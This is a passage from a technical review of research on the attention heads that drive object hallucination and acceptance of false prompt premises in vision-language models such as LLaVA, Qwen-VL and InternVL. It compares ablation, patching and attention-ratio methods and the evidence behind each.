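All four maps contain heads with positive scores and heads with negative ones. This is only weak evidence that each model has specialised hallucination heads, since some head always ranks highest and chance alone would produce both signs. Shuffling the labels "hallucinated" and "correct" among the object words and recomputing the scores many times would show how high the best head scores by chance. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the ranking was similar with 500 and 1,000 images, so chance is unlikely to explain most of the pattern in that model.

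Chameleon-30B would be the most interesting of the four to check in this way because it uses early fusion, meaning it learned from images and text together instead of having images added to a finished language model. If the check confirms its top heads, a model can develop such heads without first being a text-only model. Yang and colleagues draw conclusions about layer positions only from the two 7B models, so the evidence for the claim about middle and late layers comes mainly from two relatives of Llama 2.

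### Do these heads become rarer in larger models?

Yang and colleagues counted the "salient" heads in three LLaVA models, defined as heads whose contrastive influence score exceeds 25% of the highest score in the same model. They found 42 in the 7B model (4.1% of all heads), 37 in the 13B model (2.3%) and 10 in the 34B model (0.3%). They concluded that hallucination heads tend to diminish as models grow and receive enough further training. They suggest that larger models are better able to learn correct behaviour from data, while smaller ones are more prone to language bias.

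The count can mislead because its cut-off depends on a single head, the one with the highest score. Suppose a model has one head with a score of 0.010 and 41 heads with scores of 0.003. The cut-off is 0.0025, and the count is 42. If the top head's score were 0.013 instead, the cut-off would rise to 0.00325 and the count would drop to 1, although no head would have become less influential. A count of 10 in the 34B model could therefore mean that few heads matter, or that one head has an extreme score. A fixed cut-off, such as 0.002 for every model, would distinguish these possibilities, as would the sum of all positive scores.

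The 34B model is also from a newer generation than the other two. The 7B and 13B models are both LLaVA-1.5, while the 34B model is LLaVA-1.6, which takes images with four times as many pixels. The count barely changes between the 7B and 13B models, and the share falls from 4.1% to 2.3% mostly because the 13B model has 1,600 heads instead of 1,024. The large drop comes with the 34B model. Yang and colleagues say they can't entirely separate the effects of the base language model, the amount and sources of the data, and the way the model processes images.

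Results from another group help to separate the effect of model size from that of model generation. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification*, ranked the heads of several models in a similar way and edited the top 20 in each. The edit reduced attention to text and increased attention to the image in those heads, and a second adjustment evened out the attention weights. They then had the models write captions of up to 256 tokens. LLaVA-NeXT is another name for LLaVA-1.6.

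| Model | CHAIRs before the edit | CHAIRs after the edit | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8% | 28.8% | 44% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.3% | 31.0% | 33% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 31.2% | 22.5% | 28% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-34B | 25.7% | 23.2% | 10% |

Before any edit, LLaVA-NeXT-34B hallucinates in about half as many captions as LLaVA-1.5-7B. But LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which is no larger than the old model, shows most of the same improvement. The edit is also less effective on LLaVA-NeXT-7B than on LLaVA-1.5-7B. So a study that compared only LLaVA-1.5-7B with the 34B model would attribute to size improvements that probably came from the new generation.

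Size may still matter, because the edit does less in the larger model within each generation. But this comparison is also flawed, because the edit changes 20 heads regardless of model size. That is 2% of the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.6% of the 3,360 heads in a 34B model, where editing the same share might have worked better. The weak effect fits Yang and colleagues' view that biased heads matter less in the 34B model. But the model's remaining hallucinations could just as well come from many heads with tiny effects, or from vision encoder mistakes that editing these heads could not repair. There is fair evidence that editing a fixed number of heads helps less in larger LLaVA models, and much weaker evidence that the biased heads themselves disappear.

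### Repeating the search

Sun and colleagues also provide the closest replication of the original search. They removed single heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B and computed the same difference between hallucinated and correct words, but divided it by how much a head's effect varies from word to word:

effect size = contrastive influence score / √(variance over hallucinated words + variance over correct words)

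This favours heads that have a similar effect on every word. Suppose two heads both have a contrastive influence score of 0.005. If the first affects every word similarly and its denominator is 0.01, its effect size is 0.5. If the second gets its score from a few words and its denominator is 0.05, its effect size is 0.1. The top 20 heads by this measure were mainly in the middle and upper layers, with most in the middle. That supports the original finding on layers, although it comes from the same model and a nearly identical measure.

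The lowest scores are negative and belong to heads that correct words depend on more than hallucinated ones do, like head C in the table above. Sun and colleagues describe the 20 lowest-scoring heads as having little or no effect on hallucinated words, but this doesn't follow from the formula. A head with no effect on anything would score zero and rank somewhere in the middle. The bottom heads are therefore a poor stand-in for neutral heads in studies that compare them with the top ones.

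Sandhu and colleagues found a less clear pattern. The 32 heads they selected by ablation in LLaVA-1.5-7B are spread over 19 of its 32 layers, so at least three of those layers must be in the first half of the network. A random set of 32 heads would cover about 21 layers on average, so the selected heads are hardly more concentrated than chance. The most likely reason for the difference is that they measured only the effect on hallucinated words and didn't subtract the effect on correct ones, so their set can include early heads that all object words depend on. They note that they tested only one model family and one captioning prompt.

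There is much less evidence from free captions for newer models. Sun and colleagues applied their edit to Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, InternVL-3.5-8B and DeepSeek-VL2-4.5B, again choosing the top 20 heads in each, and CHAIRs fell by 23%, 24% and 39%. These results suggest that the search finds useful heads in other model families, but hallucination rates don't show where those heads are. Jiang and colleagues mapped the heads of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but they studied false premises in the prompt rather than free captions. The newest model with a published head-by-head map for free captions appears to be Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, from 2024.

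The heads that raise hallucinated objects could be in different layers in different model families, since the heads that models use to recognise real objects are. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) estimated how much of the effect on a model's answer passes through each head when the model classifies or locates an object. A small number of heads carried most of the effect, in the early to middle layers of LLaVA but in the middle to late layers of InternVL. The two tasks also relied on different heads.

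The LLaVA result also raises the possibility that the model recognises objects mainly in earlier layers and names absent ones mainly in later layers. However, the experiments used different tasks and measures, and the heads with the lowest contrastive scores, which most support correct words, also lie in the middle and late layers.

Other heads probably help keep false objects out of captions. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) ablated the vision heads that contributed most in its experiments and used a vision-language model to judge the resulting captions. The judge accepted 83% of captions from the intact model, 81% with five heads removed, 78% with ten and 66% with twenty. When the ablated model answered questions, it more often gave plausible but wrong answers, such as naming a common kind of object in place of the one in the picture. Removing these heads seems to leave the model more dependent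 on which things usually appear together in text. The experiment measured the accuracy of whole captions, so it doesn't show how much any one head lowers the probability of a false object.

Which heads raise hallucinated objects may depend on the kind of request as much as on the model. *Intervene-All-Paths* reports that hallucinations arise from three routes together: from the image to the words of the prompt, from the image to the words of the answer, and from text to text. The routes a model relies on depend on the format of the question and answer. A model that wrongly answers yes to "Is there a bench in the image?" may therefore be using different heads from one that adds a bench to a long description.

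## Which heads make a model accept a false statement in the prompt?

In a free caption, the model mentions the absent object on its own, but a user can also mention it first. If someone shows the model the street photograph and asks "What colour is the bench?", the question presupposes a bench, and the model may answer "brown". Two studies from 2026 searched for the heads behind such errors. Jiang and colleagues used questions about absent objects and found the heads mostly in the middle and late layers. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues used prompts that overstate the number of objects and found many of the heads in the first layer.

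### Questions that presuppose an absent object

Jiang and colleagues took their questions from MMMC, a benchmark that Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) presented in *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict*. Its questions contradict the image about an object, an attribute or a relation between objects, and each is paired with a neutral question about the same image. One language model graded 91% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers to the object questions as hallucinations, while another graded 81% that way. It is therefore safer to compare results from the same grader than to rely on the rates themselves.

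Jiang and colleagues scored each head by activation patching on 256 of the object questions. They replaced the head's output on the false-premise question with its output on the neutral question and measured how far the false answer's lead over the true one fell. The score is positive for driving heads and negative for resisting heads. A resisting head must therefore favour the true answer more when the question contains the false premise than when it doesn't. A head that carries the same visual evidence in both runs scores about zero, so the resisting heads are probably only part of what makes the model's answers depend on the image.

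The search covered five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL, LLaVA, LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3. All five had both driving and resisting heads. When Jiang and colleagues split the questions in half and ran the search on each half, the two lists of the top 30 driving heads overlapped by 80% on average, and the lists of resisting heads by 65%. Two random lists of 30 would share about one head, so the search finds mostly the same heads on new questions.

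### Many driving heads and a few strong resisting ones

In every model, the positive scores added up to more than the negative ones, with an average ratio of 1.51. The resisting effects were more concentrated. The five strongest resisting heads accounted for 27.2% of all resisting importance, while the five strongest driving heads accounted for 14.0% of all driving importance.

If the total importance of the resisting heads is scaled to 100, the total for the driving heads is 151. The five strongest resisting heads contribute about 27, and the five strongest driving heads about 21. The remaining heads contribute 73 on the resisting side and 130 on the driving side. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying averages over five models. The strongest resisting heads therefore slightly outweigh the strongest driving heads, but the driving total is larger because of its many weaker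 heads. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this imbalance is one way a false premise overrides visual evidence.

The difference in totals is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it partly follows from how the score is defined. Adding a false premise makes the false answer more likely, and each patch undoes part of that effect. If the heads' effects were additive, their scores would sum to the effect of patching every head at once, which should be positive whenever the premise misleads the model. A driving total above the resisting total would then show little more than that false premises mislead the model. The design doesn't require the resisting effects to be concentrated in fewer heads, so that result is more informative.

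### Removing the two groups

Patching measures the effect of one head at a time on the probability of a single token. To test whether the groups matter when the model writes its own answer, Jiang and colleagues set whole groups of heads to zero during generation. They used 500 questions that were not part of the search and counted the answers that followed the false premise. The driving group had 30 to 64 heads, depending on the model.

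Removing the driving heads lowered the rate in all five models, and removing the resisting heads raised it. Removing 30 of each put the rate between those two results, often close to or above the original. The resisting heads therefore substantially affect the answers despite their smaller total. When Jiang and colleagues removed the same number of random heads as a control, the rate, averaged over five draws, stayed near its original level.

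The random heads came from all layers, whereas the driving heads lie mostly in the middle to deep ones. The control shows that removing 30 to 64 heads at random isn't enough, but it leaves open whether removing that many from the deeper layers would be. Depth alone doesn't easily explain the result, though, because removing the resisting heads, which lie in the same part of the network, has the opposite effect.

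Jiang and colleagues chose the driving heads using only questions about objects, then tested the same heads on other kinds of false premise. The last column is SCI-SemanticConflict, a separate test whose prompts substitute one object for another. Each cell gives the share of answers that followed the false premise before and after removing the heads.

| Model | Absent object | False attribute | False relation | SCI-SemanticConflict |
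|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8% → 22.5% | 55.4% → 48.4% | 56.9% → 47.4% | 64.0% → 48.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5% → 25.9% | 55.7% → 44.3% | 58.8% → 55.5% | 44.6% → 39.1% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4% → 22.4% | 65.4% → 33.0% | 67.7% → 47.7% | 94.8% → 76.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0% → 42.9% | 84.9% → 59.1% | 80.3% → 62.3% | 94.0% → 75.6% |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4% → 66.1% | 94.3% → 77.4% | 92.5% → 79.5% | 99.2% → 95.0% |

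The rate fell in all 20 cases, so these heads seem to promote false premises in general, not only false objects. In LLaVA-NeXT, removing them halved the errors about both attributes and objects. But the table has no results for removing random heads, and much of the error persisted. In the two Qwen models, about four fifths of the false answers about objects remained. Other heads or the MLPs could be producing them, or the remaining heads could be compensating for the removed ones.

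In at least some models, the driving heads also help answer neutral questions. Jiang and colleagues built a version of the edit that zeroes these heads only when a detector finds a conflict between the question and the image. Accuracy on the neutral questions dropped by less than two points in three models, but it fell from 73.5% to 68.8% in InternVL3 and from 63.4% to 56.9% in LLaVA. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detector sometimes raised false alarms, or that the driving heads in these two models are less specific to conflicts. These explanations could both be true, since a false alarm lowers accuracy only if the model needed the heads for that question.

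### Prompts that overstate a count

Rudman and colleagues asked models to describe more objects than the image contains. For a photograph of two cats, the prompt might be "Describe the 4 cats in the image." They took their images from CountBench, a test of counting, and kept only those where the model gave the right number when simply asked how many objects there were. The false number was one to five higher than the true number. They let the model write up to 75 tokens and took the first number it didn't negate as its answer.

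The three models were LLaVA-OneVision-7B, Qwen2-VL-7B and Janus-Pro-7B. With two to four objects in the image, they usually corrected the prompt but repeated the false number in roughly 20% to 40% of cases. With more than four objects, they repeated it in up to 80% or 90% of cases, almost regardless of how wrong it was. Some responses described 59 cats in an image of nine. The models were also less confident of larger counts when asked directly, which may have made the prompt more likely to influence the answer.

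To find the responsible heads, Rudman and colleagues used an unusual form of mean ablation. They averaged a head's output over the T token positions of the current input, and put this average in place of its output at every position:

replacement = (1/T) Σ output of the head at position t

The usual mean ablation averages a head's output over many other inputs. This version averages it over the T positions in the current image and prompt, which keeps the head's typical output for that input but removes the differences between positions. The head's output at the token "4" has a weight of only 1/T in the average. Since an image takes up several hundred positions and the prompt perhaps a dozen, the replacement mostly reflects the head's output at image tokens.

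Rudman and colleagues ablated one head at a time and defined each head's success rate as the share of responses that switched from the false count to the true one. Ablating the top head corrected 49% of the responses in LLaVA-OneVision and 39% in Qwen2-VL. In free captions, the strongest single heads changed the probability of false words by only about one percentage point. The two measures differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that repeating a number from the prompt depends on fewer heads than producing false words in a caption.

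They then ablated the top heads together, ten in LLaVA-OneVision and Janus-Pro but only three in Qwen2-VL. In Qwen2-VL, ablating three heads corrected 67% of the responses and ablating ten corrected only 3%, probably because removing ten interfered with the model's ability to respond normally. As a control, they ablated the same number of random heads from the same layers.

| Model | Response | Before | Random heads ablated | Selected heads ablated |
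|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | repeats the false count | 42.58% | 37.80% | 1.42% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | gives the true count | 45.68% | 48.50% | 77.80% |
| Qwen2-VL | repeats the false count | 56.51% | 54.60% | 3.22% |
| Qwen2-VL | gives the true count | 37.70% | 39.00% | 70.66% |
| Janus-Pro | repeats the false count | 64.10% | 58.30% | 10.19% |
| Janus-Pro | gives the true count | 30.54% | 34.00% | 70.90% |

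The random heads come from the same layers as the selected ones, so this control is stricter than the one Jiang and colleagues used. This control makes general damage to the first layer an unlikely explanation. The models could also still count when simply asked, with accuracy changing by −1 to +4 points.

Ablating the same heads also made the models less likely to accept false colours. When Rudman and colleagues asked about a purple banana in a picture of a yellow one, for example, LLaVA-OneVision accepted the false colour in 99% of cases before the ablation and 5% after it. The rate fell from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro. The colour task used different images from those used to choose the heads, so the effect isn't limited to the original images.

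It is less clear that these heads make the model *accept* the false number, because they might instead be needed to read it. If an ablated model could no longer read the "4" in "the 4 cats", it would have only the image to go by, so it would give the true count. Rudman and colleagues found that the ablated models could still repeat a sentence from the prompt at least 96% of the time, but that sentence contained no number or colour. Numbers and colours both come directly before the noun in these prompts, so ablating heads that attach such words to their nouns would give the same results in all of these tests. Asking the ablated model which number the prompt contained would be a simple way to tell the two explanations apart.

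### The same heads in two models

LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different vision encoders but the same base language model, Qwen2-7B. Their top ten lists share five heads, and the first two places are identical. Numbering starts at zero for both layers and heads, so the top head in both lists, L0H3, is head 3 of the first layer. The other shared heads are L0H6, L0H11, L0H24 and L11H15.

The lists of ten heads for LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have four layer-0 heads in common, which is unlikely to be chance. Layer 0 has 28 heads, and LLaVA-OneVision's list includes seven of them and Qwen2-VL's includes five. Random picks of seven and five from 28 would share 1.25 heads on average, and at least four less than 1% of the time. A comparison with random lists of ten from all 784 heads in Qwen2-7B, which would share 0.13 heads on average, would exaggerate how surprising the overlap is, because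 both lists contain many heads from layer 0.

Rudman and colleagues conclude that the heads come mostly from the language model and not from the training on images, but their comparison doesn't show what the heads did in Qwen2 before it was trained on images. To find out, someone would have to ablate them in the text-only model, perhaps with a passage that mentions two cats and an instruction to describe the four cats. The same kind of head-by-head comparison that Rudman and colleagues made would show whether LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, which both descend from Llama 2, also share the heads that matter in free captions.

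### Why one study finds late heads and the other early ones

Seven of the top ten heads in LLaVA-OneVision and five of the top ten in Qwen2-VL are in layer 0. In Janus-Pro, three of the top ten are in the first two layers. None of these 30 heads is beyond layer 17, and the networks have 28 to 30 layers. Jiang and colleagues found their heads mostly in the middle to deep layers. The two studies used different models, but that is unlikely to be the main reason they disagree, because Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in all five of their models, including two from the Qwen family.

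The subject of the false statement probably isn't the main reason either, because both sets of heads influence what the models say about an object's properties. The heads chosen on counts also affect colours, and the heads chosen on objects also affect attributes. The form of the prompt could matter more, since "Describe the 4 cats" encourages the model to repeat a phrase, while the questions in MMMC call for a short answer. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, continuing a repeated phrase required a first-layer head that prepared the text for a later head. Something similar may happen when a model repeats "the 4 cats".

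A more likely explanation is that the studies intervened at different token positions. Rudman and colleagues replaced a head's output at every position, including that of the false number. Jiang and colleagues used activations from the pass over the prompt but don't specify the positions. Their paired questions can differ in length, which makes the last position the easiest to patch. If they patched only there, they would have missed most early heads. Suppose a head in layer 0 acts at the word "bench". Changing that head's output at the last position would leave the vector at "bench" unchanged, so later heads could still copy from it.

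The results in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues, 2026) fit this explanation. Lietzow and colleagues showed models recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asked either what colour the strawberry in the picture was or what colour strawberries usually are. They then patched heads between the two questions, only at the last position in the sequence. The heads that affected the answer made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads and were mostly in the second half of the network. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, all 21 heads that promoted the switch between the two answers were in layers 17 to 26 of 28. In the closely related Qwen2-VL-7B, the three heads that Rudman and colleagues selected are in layers 0 and 11. Lietzow and colleagues warn that their method may underestimate the role of components that act earlier in the sequence.

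These late heads differ from driving heads. The question about strawberries in general contains no false statement, and the heads help the model give the remembered colour that the question asks for. When Lietzow and colleagues set them to zero, 68% to 96% of the remembered answers switched to the colour in the picture. Most of this work concerns colours, but they repeated it on images with other oddities, such as a snowplow clearing sand. They found most of the same heads again in all five models, including 19 of the 21 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Setting the heads to zero switched 38% to 59% of the remembered answers, for example from "snow" to "sand". With only 17 to 33 such images per model, this is modest evidence that the heads also affect which thing the model names.

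In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) show more directly that position matters, although they patched whole layers rather than single heads. They ran nine models on an object with its normal colour and on a recoloured version, then copied a layer's vectors from the first run into the second. Patching only the last position switched the answer from the new colour to the usual one in 0% to 1% of cases, while patching all positions did so in 60% to 84%. The image positions accounted for most of the effect and the text positions for almost none, presumably because the two runs differed only in the image and later layers could still read the new colour from the image positions. With a false premise, the runs differ in the text, so the positions of the false words should matter more.

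The token positions at which attention is read can also change which heads an attention-based search finds. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by their attention to the relevant part of an image. When they changed the positions, for instance from the last token of the prompt to the words of the question, a median of 49 of the top 100 heads stayed the same, while two random halves of the same data shared 96 to 99. They ranked heads by attention, not by effect, so the size of the change may not carry over to ablation or patching.

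The replacement probably contributes too. A head in layer 0 that helps the model read any noun phrase would behave much the same with or without a false premise, so patching would miss it even though ablation would reveal it. Jiang and colleagues ablated only random heads and heads that patching had selected, so their results confirm that the late heads matter but don't rule out early ones.

The difference in scores seems less important. A success rate counts only the responses that one head can correct alone. If a head lowers the false answer's lead by 1.0 in every response, it corrects only those in which the lead was below 1.0, whereas the log-probability score counts the full 1.0 every time. Success rates therefore favour heads with a large effect on some responses over those with a small effect on all of them. This could reorder a list considerably, but it doesn't clearly explain why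 the top heads would move from the deeper layers to the first.

The count prompts would make it fairly easy to test these explanations on one model. "Describe the 2 cats in the image" and "Describe the 4 cats in the image" have the same length and differ in one token, so researchers could patch each head at the number, at the last position or at every position. If the early heads score high at the number and near zero at the last position, the choice of position explains much of the disagreement. If they score near zero at every position but still matter under mean ablation, they probably do something necessary for processing both prompts.

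### From false prompts to free captions

Both studies rely on a false statement that the model can copy. The usual caption instruction, "Please describe the image in detail", contains no false statement. A head that copies "bench" from the question to the answer therefore can't be what makes the model first write "bench" in a caption, though it could help the model mention the bench again.

The two kinds of error may also begin differently. Rudman and colleagues kept only images that the model counted correctly, so the model could get the right number from the image but followed the prompt instead. When the model writes a caption, it may mistake a shadow for a bench, and removing heads that copy from the prompt would not correct that.

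Rudman and colleagues found direct evidence against assuming that the same heads make a model accept false statements and name absent objects. They tested the ablated models on POPE, which asks whether an object is in the image without claiming that it is. Accuracy stayed at 89.3% in LLaVA-OneVision and rose by one point in the other two models. Removing the heads had nearly eliminated false counts, but it had almost no effect on errors about absent objects when the prompt asserted nothing false. POPE asks yes-or-no questions, however, so a test on captions could give a different result.

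Jiang and colleagues' driving heads are better candidates, since they affect answers about objects and lie in roughly the same layers as the heads that Yang and colleagues found in free captions. But each layer has dozens of heads, so the two sets could have no heads in common. Running both searches on LLaVA-1.5-7B would show whether they overlap. Yang and colleagues selected 20 of that model's 1,024 heads, and Jiang and colleagues selected 64 in a LLaVA model of about the same size. Random sets of 20 and 64 heads would share about one head.

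## Do these heads attend to text more and to the image less than other heads?

On average, the heads that ablation finds in free captions do attend to text more and to the image less than other heads. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the heads that most favour false objects put about five times as much attention on text as on the image. However, at least one other head in that model strongly favours text without affecting hallucination, and a head that makes another model repeat false counts attends mostly to the image. The ratio of five is also hard to interpret because it depends on which tokens count as text and how many there are.

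### Two measurements in one model

Yang and colleagues measured text attention over the instruction and the caption generated so far. Text attention was 4.75 times image attention in the hallucination heads and about 1.35 times in the comparison heads, which have the lowest contrastive influence scores. They give the second figure only in a chart label, and in the text they say only that the comparison heads divide their attention more evenly.

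Of the attention that goes to either text or the image, the hallucination heads put 83% on text and 17% on the image. The comparison heads put 57% on text and 43% on the image.

The comparison heads aren't neutral, though, because correct words depend on them more than hallucinated words do. The gap could mean that hallucination heads attend unusually little to the image, or that the comparison heads attend to it unusually strongly. Sun and colleagues made a similar measurement with a middle group. The shares below follow from their ratios:

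| Heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B | Text attention divided by image attention | Share on text | Share on image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 with the highest scores | 5.1 | 84% | 16% |
| Average heads | 2.4 | 71% | 29% |
| 20 with the lowest scores | 1.5 | 60% | 40% |

The top heads put 13 points more attention on text than the average heads do, and the bottom heads put 11 points less, so nearly half of the gap between top and bottom comes from the bottom heads. The middle row, for the average heads, is less certain than the other two because Sun and colleagues define this group as an average over all heads but later count it as 20 heads.

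The two studies agree closely, but they used the same model and chose their heads by nearly the same score, so their agreement mostly shows that the measurement is repeatable. Yang and colleagues also checked MiniGPT-4, though only the top three heads of each kind, and again found a much stronger text bias in the hallucination heads.

### Sums, averages and growing captions

Suppose a head puts 0.60 of its attention on 80 text tokens, 0.20 on 576 image tokens, and the remaining 0.20 on system tokens, the fixed opening text that tells the model it is an assistant. There are two ways to compare text with image:

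ratio of sums = 0.60 / 0.20 = 3

ratio per token = (0.60 / 80) / (0.20 / 576) ≈ 22

The sums show how the head divides its attention between text and image, while the ratio per token shows how much more weight it gives a typical text token than a typical image token. If a head weighted every token equally, its ratio of sums would be 80/576, or 0.14. Even a comparison head with a ratio of 1.35 therefore gives the average text token about 10 times the weight of the average image token. Sun and colleagues also report averages per token, and text tokens received more attention than image tokens in all three groups.

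This choice doesn't change which heads rank highest at a given word, since it multiplies every head's ratio by the same number (here 7.2). It matters more when comparing models. MiniGPT-4 has only 32 image tokens, so with 80 text tokens, a head whose ratio of sums is 3 would give the average text token only 1.2 times the weight of the average image token.

The amount of text also grows as the model writes, which raises a head's ratio of sums even when the weight of a text token relative to an image token stays the same. Suppose a head always gives each text token 20 times the weight of each of the 576 image tokens. With 20 text tokens, its ratio of sums is 20 · 20 / 576, or about 0.7, so the head appears to attend more to the image. With 120 text tokens, the ratio is about 4.2, so it appears to attend more to the text.

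This distorts comparisons between false words and true ones, since the false ones tend to come later. Comparing different heads at the same words is safer, but the contrastive score doesn't match words by position, so it may favour heads that copy from earlier words. Such heads attend heavily to text, so some of the text bias in the hallucination heads could come from how they were selected.

Yang and colleagues left out the system tokens because these often act as "attention sinks", which absorb attention but carry little specific meaning. That is sensible, but the resulting ratio of text attention to image attention doesn't show how much attention a head gives to the two combined. A head with 0.90 of its attention on system tokens, 0.08 on text and 0.02 on the image has a ratio of 4. A head with 0.10 on system tokens, 0.72 on text and 0.18 on the image has the same ratio, although it gives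 nine times as much attention to both text and the image.

Sun and colleagues assign every token to a modality, which would seem to make the system tokens part of the text. In the example with 0.60 on text, that would raise the ratio from 3 to 4. Their formula also sums attention from every position in the sequence, including the image positions. In LLaVA-1.5, the image positions come before the question and the caption, so they can't attend to either. The figures of 4.75 and 5.1 may therefore measure somewhat different things.

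### Text-heavy heads that do nothing, and an image-heavy head that matters

Yang and colleagues report that head 4 of layer 31 in LLaVA-1.5-7B relies heavily on text but does not influence hallucination. They suggest that heads like this may serve general language functions, such as keeping sentences fluent. They call reliance on text a "symptom" of hallucination heads and say it is not a criterion for finding them.

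Many text-heavy heads may not be hallucination heads. Suppose 18 of the 20 hallucination heads have a text-to-image attention ratio above 4, but so do 200 of the other 1,004 heads. A search for heads above that ratio would find most of the hallucination heads, but they would make up only 18 of the 218 heads found, or 8%.

The heads that make a model accept a false count are a different kind of exception. Rudman and colleagues looked at the attention of these heads and found no consistent pattern that would explain whether the answer came from the prompt or the image. The most influential head differed between the three models:

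- In LLaVA-OneVision, it attended almost entirely to nearby text.
- In Qwen2-VL, it divided its attention between nearby text and the image tokens.
- In Janus-Pro, it attended mostly to image tokens.

Ablating the Janus-Pro head alone corrected 31% of the false counts, so a head can make a model follow the prompt even if it attends mainly to the image. But Rudman and colleagues averaged these attention maps over all samples and showed them for the whole input and response. A head that attends to the image at most positions could still copy from the prompt at the few positions where the number matters. None of the three heads showed a clear, isolated peak on the number token.

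A head can also change how much other heads attend to the image. After Rudman and colleagues ablated the selected heads in each model, the share of attention going from the response to the image rose. The largest change in any layer was a rise of 12 percentage points in LLaVA-OneVision, 5 in Qwen2-VL and 4 in Janus-Pro, so the typical shift was smaller. These results suggest that a head's own attention weights may not reflect all of its influence on the balance between text and image.

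### Does attention shift when the word is false?

The ratios above describe how heads usually divide their attention. They don't measure whether a head attends less to the image when the model names an object that isn't there. A hallucination head could put 80% of its attention on text at every object word, whether or not the object is in the image.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Role-Break in Attention Heads*, studied this second question in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. They divided each head's attention into four shares: system tokens, image, the user's text, and the model's own words so far. They calculated each head's average shares at correct words and measured how far it departed from them at other words:

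deviation = (share at this word − average share at correct words) / standard deviation at correct words

The link between image attention and hallucination changed direction between two tasks, captioning 500 COCO images and answering 9,000 yes-or-no questions about the same images. Since the images were the same, the reversal must come from something else that differed between the tasks, such as the form of the answer or what counted as a hallucination. Even within one task, a false word could come with more image attention in some heads and less in others.

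The shifts were consistent. Wang, Jin and colleagues split the data in half and, in each half, compared false words with correct words at similar positions. The patterns of shifts in the two halves had a cosine similarity between 0.76 and 1.00, where 1 means the patterns have the same shape. A simple classifier could also use the shifts to detect hallucinations. For captions by LLaVA-1.5-7B, it ranked a random hallucinated word above a random correct one 93% of the time when it received each head's attention separately, but only 83% of the time when the researchers first averaged the heads in each layer. The averaging probably cancels out shifts in opposite directions.

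When given only each head's attention to the system tokens, the classifier still ranked the words in captions correctly 86% of the time, averaged over six models. The four shares of attention add up to one, so the share on system tokens partly reflects changes in the other three. Still, leaving out the system tokens, as Yang and colleagues did, discards information about when a head's attention is unusual.

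Wang, Jin and colleagues then sorted the hallucinated words in LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions into three clusters, one with unusually high attention to the image, one with unusually high attention to the model's own earlier words, and one with unusually low attention to the image. The clustering method always produces the number of groups the researchers choose, so this is weak evidence for three separate mechanisms. But the first cluster is hard to reconcile with the idea that models hallucinate only when they attend too little to the image. If a model mistakes a shadow for a bench, some heads might well attend strongly to the shadow.

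These results don't contradict the ratios of 4.75 and 5.1. Wang, Jin and colleagues compared true and false words across all heads and did not select heads by ablation, so their results don't show what happens in the driving heads. They also measured attention *from* the word itself, when the model had already received it as input. This is clearest in the yes-or-no task, where they forced the model to answer both "Yes" and "No". The text before the two answers is identical, so any difference in attention must arise once the model has received the answer. The researchers acknowledge that the shifts could be a cause of hallucination, a response to it or a partial self-correction.

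### Attention to the image is not the same as use of it

A head's image attention can be a poor guide to how much visual information it carries, for two reasons. First, a head may put half its attention on image tokens whose values are nearly the same for every photograph, so its output barely depends on what the photograph shows. Second, text tokens can carry visual information, because heads in early layers can copy it from the image to the positions of words such as "tree". A later head that attends to "tree" counts as text-heavy even if it is using visual information that an earlier head copied there.

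He, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Cracking the Code of Hallucination in LVLMs with Vision-aware Head Divergence*, therefore measured a head's output instead of its attention. They ran the model with and without the image, keeping the instruction and the caption so far, and calculated the distance between the head's two outputs:

vision-aware head divergence = ‖ output with image − output without image ‖

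Two invented heads, with outputs of only two numbers each, show how this can disagree with image attention:

| Head | Image attention | Output with image | Output without image | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.8, 0.1) | 0.1 |
| B | 0.10 | (0.3, 0.6) | (0.0, 0.2) | 0.5 |

Head A has five times the image attention of head B, but its output depends much less on whether there is an image.

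When He and colleagues calculated the divergence for LLaVA-1.5 at the first word of a description, a few heads had high scores and most had low ones. They then scored each word by adding up the highest head scores in each layer over all the layers. On 500 images, hallucinated object words generally had lower scores than correct ones. In one example, they removed the image after the model had hallucinated and asked it to complete the description, and the new text closely resembled the hallucinated content.

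This is better evidence than attention weights are that models rely less on the image when they hallucinate. But part of the difference in scores could again reflect the words' position in the caption. The word scores also combine heads from the whole network, so they don't show whether the heads that ablation selects are less sensitive to the image. Testing that would require calculating the divergence for those heads.

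The divergence also has some limitations as a measure of visual information:

- **It ignores direction.** A head that copies a misleading shadow from the image could have a high divergence and push the model towards "bench". He and colleagues found another problem of this kind, in which some high scores came from heads whose output surged when the image was removed. They set a head's score to zero if both the score and the size of its output without the image were unusually high for its layer.
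- **Removing the image changes more than its content.** Attention weights must still sum to one, so a head with half its attention on the image would double its weights on everything else, if nothing else changed. Its output could change considerably even if it never distinguished one photograph from another. Substituting a different photograph would be a better test of whether the head uses the content.

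### Did the heads inherit their attention from the language model?

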